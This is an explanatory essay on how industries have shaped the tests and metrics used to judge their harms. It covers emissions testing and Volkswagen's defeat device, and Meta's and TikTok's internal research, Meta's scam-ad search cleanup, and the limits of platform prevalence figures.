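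The new test, known as WLTP, became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, reaches 131 kilometres an hour and takes more account of optional equipment. In German drivers' records, the ICCT found a gap of about 8 percent for cars new in 2018, but the gap had grown to 14 percent by 2022. The European Commission has since collected readings from fuel meters that new cars must carry. Its first results, published in 2024 for cars registered in 2021, showed that real emissions were 24 percent above the official figure for petrol cars and 18 percent above for diesels. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official figure, largely because that figure was based on owners driving on electricity far more than they did.

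The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association eventually acknowledged that the old test was outdated and supported the new one. It also pointed out that no laboratory figure can match every driver. But the industry benefited from the old test throughout the decade or so that governments spent agreeing on its replacement.

### Exploiting a test and cheating on it

Volkswagen's diesel scandal differed in that it concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the company broke the law. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that lawyers call a defeat device. The software used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise a laboratory test, and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit.

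The ICCT commissioned road tests from West Virginia University, which published the results in 2014. Two Volkswagen diesels emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW diesel mostly stayed within it, so a clean diesel was possible. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. California's regulators kept testing, and US officials refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. Volkswagen had sold cars with the software since the 2009 model year. It admitted this in September 2015 and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

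Over-inflating a tyre before an emissions test and writing software that detects the test both make a car look cleaner than it is. The rules tolerated the first but prohibited the second, known as a defeat device, which also depended on concealment. A regulator can find a permitted trick by reading its own rules and end it by changing them. To find a defeat device, it has to test the product in conditions the maker did not expect. By that standard, ventilation holes in cigarettes legally exploited the test, although their physical effect was close to that of a defeat device because they worked on the smoking machine but often failed when people smoked.

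Many carmakers reduced their diesels' pollution controls in cool weather, saying that this protected the engine. EU law allows reductions for that purpose in limited circumstances. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a system that worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius could not be lawful if the controls were reduced for most of the year.

After the scandal, Europe added a road test, so carmakers could no longer pass by performing well only in the laboratory. Since 2017, testers have driven new models on public roads with a portable analyser attached to the exhaust. The test covers nitrogen oxides and fine particles, but it sets no limit for carbon dioxide, and at first it let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

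### Outside measurement of digital products

In both industries, the correction began with a measurement the manufacturer did not control. RIVM could run any cigarette on its own machine, and the West Virginia researchers could put an analyser in the boot of a car. Outsiders can't test a social media platform this way because, although they can find hateful posts, only the platform has the full record of who saw them. Rival cigarette makers found the problem with Barclay cigarettes by examining the filter, but rival platforms have no access to each other's viewing records. AI chatbots are more like cars because anyone can question the public version, though the developer may change the model before a second team can repeat the test.

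Tobacco companies and health ministries agree on what a milligram of tar is, even when they disagree about how a smoking machine should puff. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, so an independent figure for it can differ from a company's without either being wrong. A gap of 40 percent would therefore mean less for hate speech than it does for carbon dioxide.

The way the gap between test and real use develops is more likely to carry over to digital harm measures. The smoking machine and the driving cycle both became less accurate as manufacturers spent years designing products that did well on a fixed, public test, though neither test was created to hide harm. The same could happen to a digital harm measure that was sound when its designers chose it, so checking it once is not enough. Regulators also have a legitimate reason to keep an old measure, because changing it breaks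 the comparison with earlier years. In 1978 the FTC gave that reason, along with a lack of evidence about real smokers, for not changing how much of the filter its machine covered.

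## What internal company documents show about measurement choices

Internal messages sometimes show why a company preferred a particular measure, because employees write down what they want it to achieve. Road tests can prove that a carmaker's official emissions figure is too low, but not why the carmaker preferred it. Since late 2025, lawsuits and leaks have made public many internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a few from TikTok. In some of them, staff openly discuss how a study or a search result will affect the company. For others, the only evidence of motive is what the company's opponents say in court.

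### The youth study that Meta's lawyers resisted

Thousands of people and school districts are suing Meta over the mental health of young users. A company in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents but may withhold confidential legal advice under attorney-client privilege. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained that Meta was abusing this privilege, and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for it in the log of withheld documents. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to reconsider its claims on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. Haber's *Meta'nın gençlik dosyasında yüzde 93 şoku! Binlerce belge neden gizlendi?* (2026), a Turkish news report, says Meta had wrongly withheld or blacked out about 93 percent of the documents re-examined. The plaintiffs have asked the court to penalise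 the company.

Some of the documents became public in October, and Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who helped develop the selective-sharing model, published long extracts. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Meta's researchers complained that the legal department was trying to "block or redesign" a study they were running with the University of Chicago on young people's social and emotional lives.

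The researchers then tried to find out what the lawyers would accept. They asked whether a study with questions only about social support and positive outcomes would win approval, and whether adding more positive questions would help. They asked if it was true that the lawyers would reject any longitudinal study (one that follows the same people over time). They also asked whether they could run one that was not specifically about Facebook or Instagram.

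Any of these changes would have limited what the study could find. Questions about positive outcomes cannot detect depression, and a study that leaves out Facebook and Instagram cannot connect a change in mood to either of them. If a single survey finds that heavy users are more anxious, Instagram may be making teenagers anxious, or anxious teenagers may be spending more time on Instagram. A longitudinal study follows the same teenagers over time, which shows which came first. That would not prove cause and effect, but without it a company can answer almost any worrying result by pointing out that correlation is not causation.

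O'Connor takes the exchange as evidence that Meta's lawyers were steering the study away from harm. That is plausible, but the extracts include the researchers' questions and not the lawyers' answers. The lawyers may have objected to any study of teenagers because plaintiffs could use the results in court. Even then, they would have been judging the design by the company's legal exposure, which is a very direct conflict of interest. The exchange also shows that Meta's employees disagreed, and that some wanted to measure the harm properly.

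The study seems to have gone ahead in some form. A Stanford psychiatrist testified at New Mexico's trial of Meta about Project MYST (the Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends Survey). Meta also ran this survey with the University of Chicago. The Albuquerque Journal reported that it tracked about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. One in three teenagers and one in ten parents reported compulsive use of Meta's platforms, and parental involvement had little effect on teenagers' problematic use.

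If this was the same study, the lawyers did not stop it or limit it to positive questions, and it included questions about Meta's own products. But Meta never published it, and the findings became public only because New Mexico's lawyers obtained them. The result about parents was awkward for Meta, which promotes parental supervision as a way to keep teenagers safe.

### The plan for a National Academies study

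In other documents from the same release, Meta staff discussed working with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, on an assessment of social media and youth mental health. They wanted to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore." If they could not influence the Academies enough, they planned to turn to another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded", according to *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026).

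Suggesting questions to an outside body is normal, and a platform may know better than anyone which questions its data can answer. Excluding product features is much harder to defend, because researchers could not then conclude that an Instagram feature is part of the problem, however well they ran the assessment. Of all the documents, this one is the most direct evidence that a company wanted to control how the problem was framed.

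None of O'Connor's extracts shows that the plan succeeded. In Meta's defence, its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) cites a National Academies report, which it describes as showing that social media has no population-level effect on adolescent mental health. But the extracts do not connect the plan to that report, and they are no reason to dismiss the report's conclusions.

O'Connor also describes a document in which staff compared possible survey questions. They preferred to ask whether Meta's interests in youth mental health match those of parents, rather than how effective Meta is at solving the problems on its platforms. They thought the second question presumed that something was wrong, and they already knew that the company's messaging could change people's answers to the first. O'Connor treats this as another case of design bias, but it is a weaker one, because both questions measure Meta's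 reputation and companies routinely test the wording of reputation surveys. The choice of question would become a problem if Meta presented the answers as evidence about teenagers' safety.

Meta replied to the lawsuits in January 2026, months before these documents came out. It said that plaintiffs' lawyers had "selectively cited" its internal documents to build a misleading story, and that teenagers' mental health depends on many things, including academic pressure, school safety and substance abuse. It also listed decisions that may have cost it money, such as making teenagers' accounts private by default. The reply fairly answers the charge that Meta never put safety first, but it doesn't explain why staff would want an outside assessment to leave out product features.

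### Scam advertisements and the searches regulators ran

In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, many with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) uses internal documents by finance, legal, public policy and safety staff to describe what Meta did next.

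Anyone can search Meta's advertisements by keyword in its public database, the Ad Library. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using it as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent advertisements, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams they found from both the library and Meta's platforms. They described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. They wrote that the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

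Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were falling. Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because staff had also removed the advertisements from the platforms, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. That is true, but it leaves open how many fewer. If a platform carried 100,000 scam advertisements and the company deleted only the 2,000 that turned up in regulators' favourite searches, 98,000 would remain.

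| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams that the regulators' searches find | 2,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Scams on the whole platform | 100,000 | 98,000 | −2% |

The regulators' test was sound as long as their searches roughly sampled what was on the platform. Once Meta knew the search terms and cleaned up those results, the sample no longer represented the rest of the platform. A regulator could check for this by searching with unusual words or by drawing advertisements at random.

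Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 percent in a year. This is better evidence of a general decline, because users come across scams without searching for them. But reports may also fall because people who get no response stop reporting what they see. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudulent messages, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*.

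Meta added the tactic to what staff called a "general global playbook" and used it in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff built a list of keywords meant to imitate what regulators might search for. They also changed the library so that searches returned only active advertisements by default, which left out those Meta had already blocked. Whenever someone searched, Meta's systems also rechecked every advertisement that appeared and could remove any they had missed before. Regulators who searched the library were therefore helping to clean up the sample they were inspecting. Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because they expected regulators to object.

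The documents show a clear financial motive for not verifying all advertisers. Meta staff estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 percent, which would have been about $7.9 billion in 2024. They also knew that verification partly worked, because Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which required it, found that it immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29 percent.

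Even that figure depended on where Meta measured. When verification blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries. Staff wrote that the harm would move along with the revenue. A government that counts scams only within its borders would record the full improvement, even though some of the victims would now be in other countries. Measuring so narrowly made both the regulation and the company look better than they should have.

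The definition of a scam also affected what Meta would count. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and staff found that only 23 percent, or about 34, broke the platform's rules. The others included fake concert tickets and job offers from people posing as big technology companies. A Meta presentation said these broke the spirit of the policy "but not the letter". A prevalence estimate based on Meta's rules would have missed about 112 of the 146.

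However, the police list was not a random sample. Meta's filters had probably removed many of the scams that clearly broke its rules, so the scams that remained would tend to be those the rules didn't cover. The documents also don't suggest that Meta wrote narrow rules to report a lower figure. Its own staff found the gaps and described them in writing. Rules for removing content have to avoid catching honest advertisers, and a definition that suits that purpose can be a poor measure of harm.

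### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta and the research company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. The study, called Project Mercury, became public through a filing by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. People who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others, according to an internal document quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*, which summarises Reuters' reporting.

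Both sides agree that Meta ended the project and did not publish the findings. The school districts allege that Meta stopped because it disliked the result. They also allege that it kept the findings from Congress and told legislators it had no definitive evidence of harm to teenage users, according to TechSpot. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed and denies deliberately withholding results, TechCentral.ie reported. In a statement to CNBC, repeated by Biometric Update, Stone described the allegations as based on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

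Meta's explanation could be correct. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have given it up, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. Comparing them with people who stayed on Facebook does not remove this problem. The published quotation also gives no numbers, so the improvement may have been tiny.

But anyone planning such a study would know about this weakness before it started. Meta's account would be convincing if its staff raised a serious problem in writing before they saw the results, or discovered one they could not have anticipated. If they first objected after the results came in, the objection would look more like a reason found afterwards. It would also help to know how Meta treated studies with the same weakness but more favourable results. The published extracts are too short to settle either point. Project Mercury therefore shows that Meta had an unfavourable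 result and did not publish it, but the motive remains an allegation.

### TikTok's experiments with safety features

New York is suing TikTok for allegedly designing its platform to addict children and misleading users about its safety. In October 2026 a judge unsealed new parts of the state's complaint, which describe two kinds of experiment. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) covers the first, which involved a tool called Algo Refresh. TikTok offered the tool to users who wanted to reset their recommendations, for example to get away from disturbing videos. The state says it did nothing for some of the users who switched it on.

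Bloomberg had already reported on the other experiment from a confidential TikTok document. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) described that report in August. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) explains how New York then used Bloomberg's reporting in its complaint.

| | Placebo experiment | Withheld feature |
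|---|---|---|
| When | 2023 | From 2021 |
| Who | Thousands of users who had switched on a safety tool | 10 percent of US users, about 15 million people |
| What happened | The tool appeared to be on but did nothing | TikTok did not give them a new safety feature |
| What TikTok studied | Time on the platform and advertising revenue | Time on the platform |
| Evidence | New York's complaint, which quotes an internal chat | A confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg reported on |

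According to the complaint, a product manager for digital well-being warned in the chat that users might find the placebo misleading. The manager wrote that the feature was about "transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice. In a court filing, it confirmed that some users in its tests may keep "the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. TikTok thus confirmed the general practice of withholding features, but not the use of a placebo.

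Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't is the best way to find out whether it works. Giving the second group a placebo improves the comparison in one respect, because some people may feel calmer just from pressing a button marked "refresh". But this differs ethically from a medical trial, where patients agree to take part and know they might get the placebo. The users in New York's account had asked for protection and believed they were getting it.

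If New York's complaint is right, TikTok chose to measure how much safety features reduced viewing time and advertising. An experiment with the same groups could have counted how many disturbing videos each group saw. A teenager in the group without the new feature died by suicide after TikTok had shown him videos about suicide and self-harm. One case cannot show whether the feature would have prevented his death, but comparing what millions of users saw with and without it could show whether it reduced their exposure to disturbing videos. TikTok may have made that comparison too, and New York's lawyers would have had little reason to mention it in the complaint.

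### How far internal documents can be trusted

A company's opponents choose most of the internal documents that the public sees. Plaintiffs quote the messages that help them, and both they and leakers can leave out a routine memo in which a manager approves a rigorous study. Stone said that the scam documents "present a selective view". His one specific example was an internal estimate that scams and other banned advertisements would bring in 10.1 percent of Meta's revenue in 2024. He called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give Reuters.

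The company also selects which documents to disclose. Meta had kept the messages about the youth study out of the lawsuit by claiming legal privilege, and O'Connor says the plaintiffs are still seeking thousands more documents, so the missing ones may include more damaging material as well as harmless material. A trial can correct for both kinds of selection, because each side can produce the rest of a conversation and question the people who wrote it. This is why Judge Kessler's findings about tobacco are stronger evidence than newspaper extracts. Many of the social media cases, however, are ending before a trial is complete. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, which ended a trial, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). TikTok settled with Alabama the following month.

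A document's reliability also depends on who wrote it and for whom. The researchers who complained about Meta's lawyers were one side of an internal dispute. The staff who reported finding no scams for four days were describing their own success and had good reason to make it sound impressive. Because neither group was writing for outsiders, their statements about what they were trying to do are more believable than a press release, but their statements about what they achieved need separate evidence.

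Meta staff planned to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in young people's mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. One executive hoped for a "take-down piece" from someone called Gellman, presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman. But Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt, and the psychologist Candice Odgers, a prominent critic of Haidt's argument, says Meta never tried to shape her public statements. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, points out that Meta could have plotted against Haidt and his research could still be weaker than its supporters think.

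The researcher danah boyd also disagrees with Haidt, and did not know about the plan. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) complains that people now doubt the sincerity of scholars who reached their views independently. Others besides companies also have an interest in the answer. boyd recalls showing a state attorney general a review of online dangers to children. The attorney general disliked the findings and told boyd to find different data.

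Internal documents also can't show how common such interference is. Most of these documents come from Meta, which has faced an exceptional number of lawsuits and leaks, and nobody knows how many of its studies went ahead without interference. Comparing companies by their leaked documents would also be misleading. O'Connor observes that companies have put explicit plans to interfere with science in writing less often since such documents got tobacco and fossil fuel companies into trouble. A company with nothing incriminating in its files may have behaved well, or its staff may have discussed the design of its studies without leaving a written record.

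## Platform reports of harmful content compared with what users report

Meta and YouTube regularly publish estimates of how often people see content that breaks their rules. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because only the platforms have the viewing records, but anyone can ask users what they have seen. In 2021 Meta reported that 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram showed bullying or harassment. In an internal Meta survey the same year, more than a quarter of Instagram users said they had witnessed bullying in the previous week. Although both figures could be accurate, Meta published only the first.

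### How platforms calculate the rate

Meta estimates prevalence from a random sample of content views, or times a post appeared on someone's screen. Reviewers check each view against Meta's rules, and Meta divides the number of violating views by the total. If they check 100,000 views and 50 show hate speech, another sample of the same size could easily contain 36 or 64, so Meta usually publishes a range. To make the estimate more precise, it samples more heavily where it expects violations and then corrects for the oversampling. For the rarest violations, it still finds too few cases and publishes only an upper limit.

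This method's strength is that it samples from all views, so it includes harmful posts that Meta's software missed and no user reported. An academic group that Facebook convened judged the approach reasonable in 2019, and the accounting firm EY later audited the enforcement figures and found them fairly stated. However, an audit, like the inspections at the tobacco industry's laboratory, can confirm that the company ran its test correctly but not that it chose the right test.

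Prevalence is also an average over everyone who uses the platform. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling on child safety, quotes an internal Meta presentation from June 2023: "Teens have worse integrity experiences than adults." Suppose teenagers account for a tenth of all views, and 0.14 percent of what they see breaks the rules, compared with 0.04 percent for adults. The published figure would be 0.05 percent, and nobody outside the company would know that the rate for teenagers was three and a half times the rate for adults.

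YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. When YouTube introduced the measure in April 2021, it put the rate at 0.16 to 0.18 percent for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70 percent lower than three years earlier. The threefold difference between this rate and Facebook's does not measure the platforms' relative harm, because YouTube combines all kinds of violation in one figure, while Meta reports each kind separately. The two companies also have different rules, and watching a ten-minute video is different from scrolling past a post.

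The other common figure is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. It leaves out harmful posts that nobody found. In September 2026, when New Mexico took Facebook to trial over its statements about privacy and content moderation, Facebook argued that it removes 99 percent of content that violates its standards, according to Schuettler (2026), in *Jury*. To know that, Facebook would need a good estimate of the violating content it had failed to remove. Its published figures of around 99 percent are proactive rates, which don't include that estimate. If the argument rested on those rates, it treated the share of removed content that Facebook found first as the share of violating content that Facebook removed.

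*Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions, covering data protection, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook applied its rules equally to everyone. But jurors found the state had not proved that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, Schuettler writes. In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, citing 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years. Meta had argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and it has signalled that it will appeal, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). The size of the penalty is therefore poor evidence about Facebook's enforcement figures.

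### From a share of views to a share of people

At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, a user who sees 1,000 posts a day, or 7,000 a week, would see an average of 3.5 violating posts a week.

The number of users who see violating posts depends on how evenly those posts are distributed. If every view has the same 0.05 percent chance of showing a violating post, about 97 percent of users with 7,000 views a week will see at least one that week. But if all the violating posts go to 5 percent of users, each of those users sees 70 a week and everyone else sees none.

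| Who sees the violating posts | Users who see at least one in a week | Average number for each user who sees any |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at equal risk | 97% | 3.6 |
| Only 5% of users | 5% | 70 |

Both rows have the same prevalence. In the first, nearly everyone occasionally sees something unpleasant. In the second, one user in twenty sees ten violating posts a day, which could do serious harm if the posts are about suicide or eating disorders. Actual exposure probably falls between the two, but there is reason to expect it to be somewhat concentrated among certain users, because recommendation software shows people more of what has already held their attention. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that such recommendations can create harmful feedback loops.

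Directly measuring how exposure to harmful content varies among users would be expensive, because Meta would have to label everything that a sample of users saw. For 1,000 users with 1,000 views each per day, that is seven million labels a week. Cost is a plausible reason for not publishing the full distribution. It is a weaker reason for not publishing prevalence for teenagers alone, since Meta already estimates its users' ages and could sample teenagers' and adults' views separately.

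### When the rules change

Prevalence counts only content the platform prohibits, so it falls when the platform prohibits less. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct, for example by allowing users to allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It also stopped using software to search for less serious violations and said it would rely on users to report them.

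A hypothetical platform has one billion views a week, of which 500,000 are of hateful posts. The company then changes its rules to permit some of these posts, which account for 40 percent of the hateful views. The published rate falls immediately, although users see the same posts as before. The third column shows what would happen if the new rules also led people to post more, so that views of content the old rules prohibited rose by half.

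| | Old rules | New rules, same posts | New rules, 50% more views of such posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views that the old rules would count | 500,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Views that the current rules count | 500,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Published prevalence | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.045% |

In the last column, users see 50 percent more of what the company used to classify as hate speech, but the company can report a 10 percent fall in hate speech under its current definition.

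The figures here are invented, and Meta has not published the data that would show the size of the real effect. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. But Meta measured prevalence after the change under the new rules, so unchanged prevalence of hateful conduct could mean that users were seeing more of the content the old rules prohibited.

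However, Meta presented the rule change as a defence of free expression, and there is no sign that it made the change to improve its figures. It has also published unfavourable figures. The same report showed bullying and harassment on Facebook rising from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rising from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Several rates rose again later in 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better training for reviewers and changes in how they labelled the samples. A reported rate can therefore also rise without any change in what users see. When YouTube launched its own measure, it warned that the rate might rise for a while after it tightened a rule.

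Meta could largely solve the problem by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new rules for a year or so. Readers could then see how much of any change came from the rule change. The second labelling would add costs only for the sample, which is a tiny fraction of what Meta's reviewers and software already check.

Outsiders can also keep using the same definition when a platform changes its own. Campaign groups such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate do their own counts of abusive comments, but a raw count may rise just because people are commenting more. Politicians and celebrities also attract far more abuse than most people, so an increase under their posts may not reflect the rest of the platform. Campaign groups have their own interest in the result, too. A convincing count would use the same accounts and definition before and after the change, report abusive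 comments as a share of all comments, and have graders who did not know which period each comment came from.

### Ranking posts by reach or by engagement

Facebook's best-known argument over metrics was about how to measure popularity, not how to define harm. From 2020, Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, used CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook owned, to post daily lists of the links with the most engagement (reactions, comments and shares). Right-wing commentators usually dominated the lists. Facebook objected that engagement does not show what most people see, and that a ranking by reach, the number of people who see a post, would look quite different.

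It was reasonable to object that engagement doesn't measure what most people see. A post that makes a small group furious can collect more comments than a recipe that ten times as many people scroll past. Reach is better for describing a typical user's feed, and engagement is better for showing what provokes people and spreads. In August 2021 Facebook published its first report on its most widely viewed content, covering the second quarter of that year, and much of the list was harmless.

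Days later the *New York Times* revealed that Facebook had prepared the same kind of report for the first quarter and shelved it. Its most viewed link, with nearly 54 million views in the United States, was a news article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Facebook then released the report. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, said the company had considered publishing it earlier but had wanted to make fixes first.

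The shelved report is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the argument about metrics, because Facebook preferred reach as a metric and used it in both reports. It withheld the quarter with an embarrassing result and published the next one. Stone's explanation may be true, but Facebook released the shelved report within days of the news coverage, so whatever still needed fixing did not prevent publication. Facebook later cleaned up the scam advertisements that regulators were likely to search for, which also improved the results people saw without changing the measure.

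### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user protection team from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In October 2021 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to warn that the company's measures were missing most of the harm that users experienced. He made the warning public in 2023 and testified about it in the US Senate.

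Much of the evidence came from a survey that Instagram ran in 2021 with about 238,000 users aged 13 and over. It asked whether they had had various bad experiences on Instagram in the last seven days, rather than whether a post broke a rule. Court filings and press reports have since disclosed some of the answers.

| Experience in the previous seven days | Group | Share who said yes |
|---|---|---|
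| Witnessed bullying | All ages | 28% |
| Was the target of bullying | All ages | 8% |
| Saw unwanted nudity or sexual images | Ages 13–15 | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | Ages 13–15 | 13% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | Ages 13–15 | 8% |

State attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 compared the bullying results with the company's public report for the third quarter of 2021, in which Meta reported that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views on Instagram. They argued that the published figure gave the false impression that bullying was rare.

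Meta replied that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and the arithmetic supports this. If prevalence were 0.055 percent and every user faced the same risk, 28 percent of users would see at least one bullying post after about 600 views, or about 85 views a day for a week. Many users view more than that. The survey therefore does not show that the prevalence figure was wrong.

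The upper limits that Meta publishes for rare violations are even less informative. For suicide and self-injury content on Instagram, it reported a prevalence below 0.05 percent. If teenagers see 1,000 posts a day, a prevalence of 0.0012 percent, or one view in about 84,000, would mean that 8 percent of them see such a post in a given week. At a prevalence just under 0.05 percent, about 97 percent would. Both prevalences are below Meta's limit, so a parent would learn almost nothing about the risk from it.

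The two measures also cover different events. A sexual message from a stranger may be the worst thing that happens to a 14-year-old all year, but a sample of posts will not include it. Users may also call something bullying that Meta's rules allow. For example, a cruel joke that only classmates understand looks innocent to a reviewer who doesn't know them. In such cases the teenager may be the better judge of whether harm occurred, though the reviewer is more consistent.

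Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said that self-reported surveys are notoriously problematic, and this one had obvious weaknesses. People misremember dates and may count something from last month as last week. Those who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer, and even a sample of 238,000 doesn't correct for that. But the bias would have to be very large to account for the results. If people who had received unwanted sexual advances were twice as likely to respond, the true rate for a single week among users aged 13 to 15 would be about 7 percent instead of 13, which would still be alarming.

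Meta told reporters in 2023 that surveys like this one had led it to create features such as warnings to people who were about to post a hurtful comment. Meta deserves credit for acting on the surveys, but doing so makes unreliability a poor reason to withhold the results altogether. It could have published them with a note about their limits. This does not prove that Meta chose prevalence because the number was smaller, since prevalence is also easier to audit and to compare between quarters. But the survey results that Meta withheld gave a much worse impression.

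Some harms involve no prohibited content. According to an internal presentation from August 2022, cited by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4 percent were on it at times likely to displace sleep. The posts that keep someone awake may themselves be harmless. According to another internal document, from 2019, 26 percent of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Such a recommendation can put a child in danger before anyone has posted or sent anything that breaks a rule.

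Estimates of problematic use also vary with the method. *One in three teens 'experienced problematic use' of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026) reports that Linda Singer, the state's lawyer in the New Mexico trial, told jurors in closing arguments that Meta's undisclosed research had found problematic use in one in three teenagers. That is nearly double the 18.3 percent in the 2022 presentation. Teenagers may say they have lost control when their behaviour over one week looks ordinary, and the two studies may have used different thresholds. Either figure would have been more useful to parents than a prevalence estimate, which cannot include this harm.

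### What independent surveys can add

Surveys that a platform does not run avoid its conflict of interest, but they often cannot show which platform was responsible. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 1,316 American teenagers, 46 percent said they had experienced at least one of six kinds of online bullying or harassment. That figure covers their whole lives and all their online activity, so it cannot be used to check a weekly figure for Instagram.

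New Mexico relied heavily on its own survey of school students in its case. In 2023, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25 percent more likely to have attempted suicide. These associations do not show whether the social media use or the mental health problems came first. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, adjusted the data for other factors in the survey and estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media.

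The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found this analysis reasonable and gave little weight to an expert for Meta who criticised it. Three other experts testified for Meta that existing studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems, but the judge thought they had taken too narrow a view of the evidence. A judge has to reach a decision on the evidence available, and accepting Ward's estimate for that purpose does not settle the scientific question, because an adjustment can only account for things the survey asked about.

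The estimate also concerned social media in general. The judge quotes Pew figures for 2024, when 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent used TikTok and 50 percent used Instagram. The state's representative testified that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion, which means threatening to release intimate images of someone. The judge therefore reduced the amount Meta had to pay.

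Independent researchers could reduce the problem by asking teenagers the same questions about each platform they use. Even if teenagers exaggerate or forget, they probably do so to a similar extent for Instagram and TikTok, so comparing the two figures would be more reliable than using either alone. The comparison would still need to account for who uses each platform and for how long.

### The New Mexico judgment on Meta's reports

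In New Mexico's child safety case, a court directly assessed Meta's enforcement reports. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. In March 2026, after a trial of about seven weeks, a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law. According to Lee, in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, jurors worked from a checklist of things Meta had allegedly known and failed to disclose, including the prevalence of content about teenage suicide.

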